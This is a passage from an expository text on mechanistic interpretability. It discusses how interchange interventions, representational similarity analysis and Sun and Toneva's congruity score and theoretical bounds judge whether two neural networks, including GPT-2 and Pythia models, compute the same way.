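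The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Suppose network H does G's task with a single unit that is 1 when the answer is yes. MAS can exchange H's unit with the difference between G's units, and with rescaling the exchange works perfectly in every direction. G and H share an algorithm if we judge by the program that copies a finished answer, but not if we judge by the program with two gates, because H's layer has no separate values for "or" and "and".

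RSA does detect a difference. G's layer separates the input (0, 0) from (1, 1), while H's layer represents them identically, and the Pearson correlation between the two layers' squared distances is 0. This counts in favour of RSA if one accepts the program with two gates, because the separation is then a trace of the procedure. But the separation lies along the sum of G's units, and swapping the sum never changes G's answer, so someone who counts only the activity that drives behaviour would call it a nuisance feature.

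*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses several ways to respond. A researcher could accept any explanation that lets her predict and control the network, instead of seeking a single one. The perfect exchange between G and H is enough for that purpose. If she wants a single explanation, she needs stricter criteria, or several criteria that an explanation must meet together.

### Comparing sets of implementations

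Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to avoid choosing an explanation. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. A researcher could then establish that two networks work in the same way without being able to explain how they work. If a small language model were equivalent to a large one, she could study the small one instead.

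Their method combines an intervention with a correlational measure. The researcher first finds the components of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task. By altering these components, she produces variants that should all work in the same way as the original. She then takes two variants of one network and one of the other, and asks whether the first variant's activity is closer to its sibling's than to the outsider's. Closeness here means how well linear maps can turn each network's activity into the other's. She makes the same comparison from the other network's side and repeats both for n rounds. If s is the number of times the sibling was closer, the score is

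congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the networks work the same way, the sibling should be closer about half the time. With two comparisons per round, s/n and the congruity are then both 1. If the sibling is always closer, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0. Differences in irrelevant components would decide a single comparison of P with R. Comparing whole families of variants is meant to prevent this.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method on six transformers they had written by hand, so they knew how each one worked. The transformers decided whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted. With 100 variants of each, congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, so comparing their answers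 alone would hardly have distinguished them.

They then applied the method to language models completing a sentence with the right name. Earlier studies had concluded that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs from different families scored higher than expected, for unclear reasons. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment because both the variants and the expected answer depend on circuits other researchers had identified, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows that a network can have more than one valid circuit.

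Sun and Toneva also prove limits in both directions. Let D be the distance between two interpretations, defined as how far an implementation of one can be from the nearest implementation of the other. Let d be the distance between the two networks' representations. Under certain assumptions,

D ≤ d + κ₁ + κ₂ + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ + 2ω

and

D ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (λ + 1).

Each κ measures how much the implementations of one interpretation can differ among themselves. Each δ is an upper bound on how far a network's layers are from being a linear translation of its output, and Δ is an upper bound on the difference between the two networks' outputs. ω is the error in recovering the relevant parts of a circuit from the representations, and λ measures how strongly a small change in the circuit can affect the representations. If all these terms are small, similar representations imply similar interpretations.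 Very different representations imply different interpretations if d is larger than the terms subtracted from it.

This is the best theoretical support for using a correlational measure to judge shared computation, but large δ terms can make the theorem's limits uninformative. P's output is a, from which no linear map can recover 3b, so δ for P is at least 3. The same is true of R. The mismatch between their layers is also 3 in each direction, or at most 6 in total, so the lower limit on D is zero or less. Under the theorem, the low similarity of P and R is therefore not evidence that they work differently, which is correct. For P and T, the two δ terms add more than 6 to the upper limit, so their high similarity is almost no evidence that they work alike.
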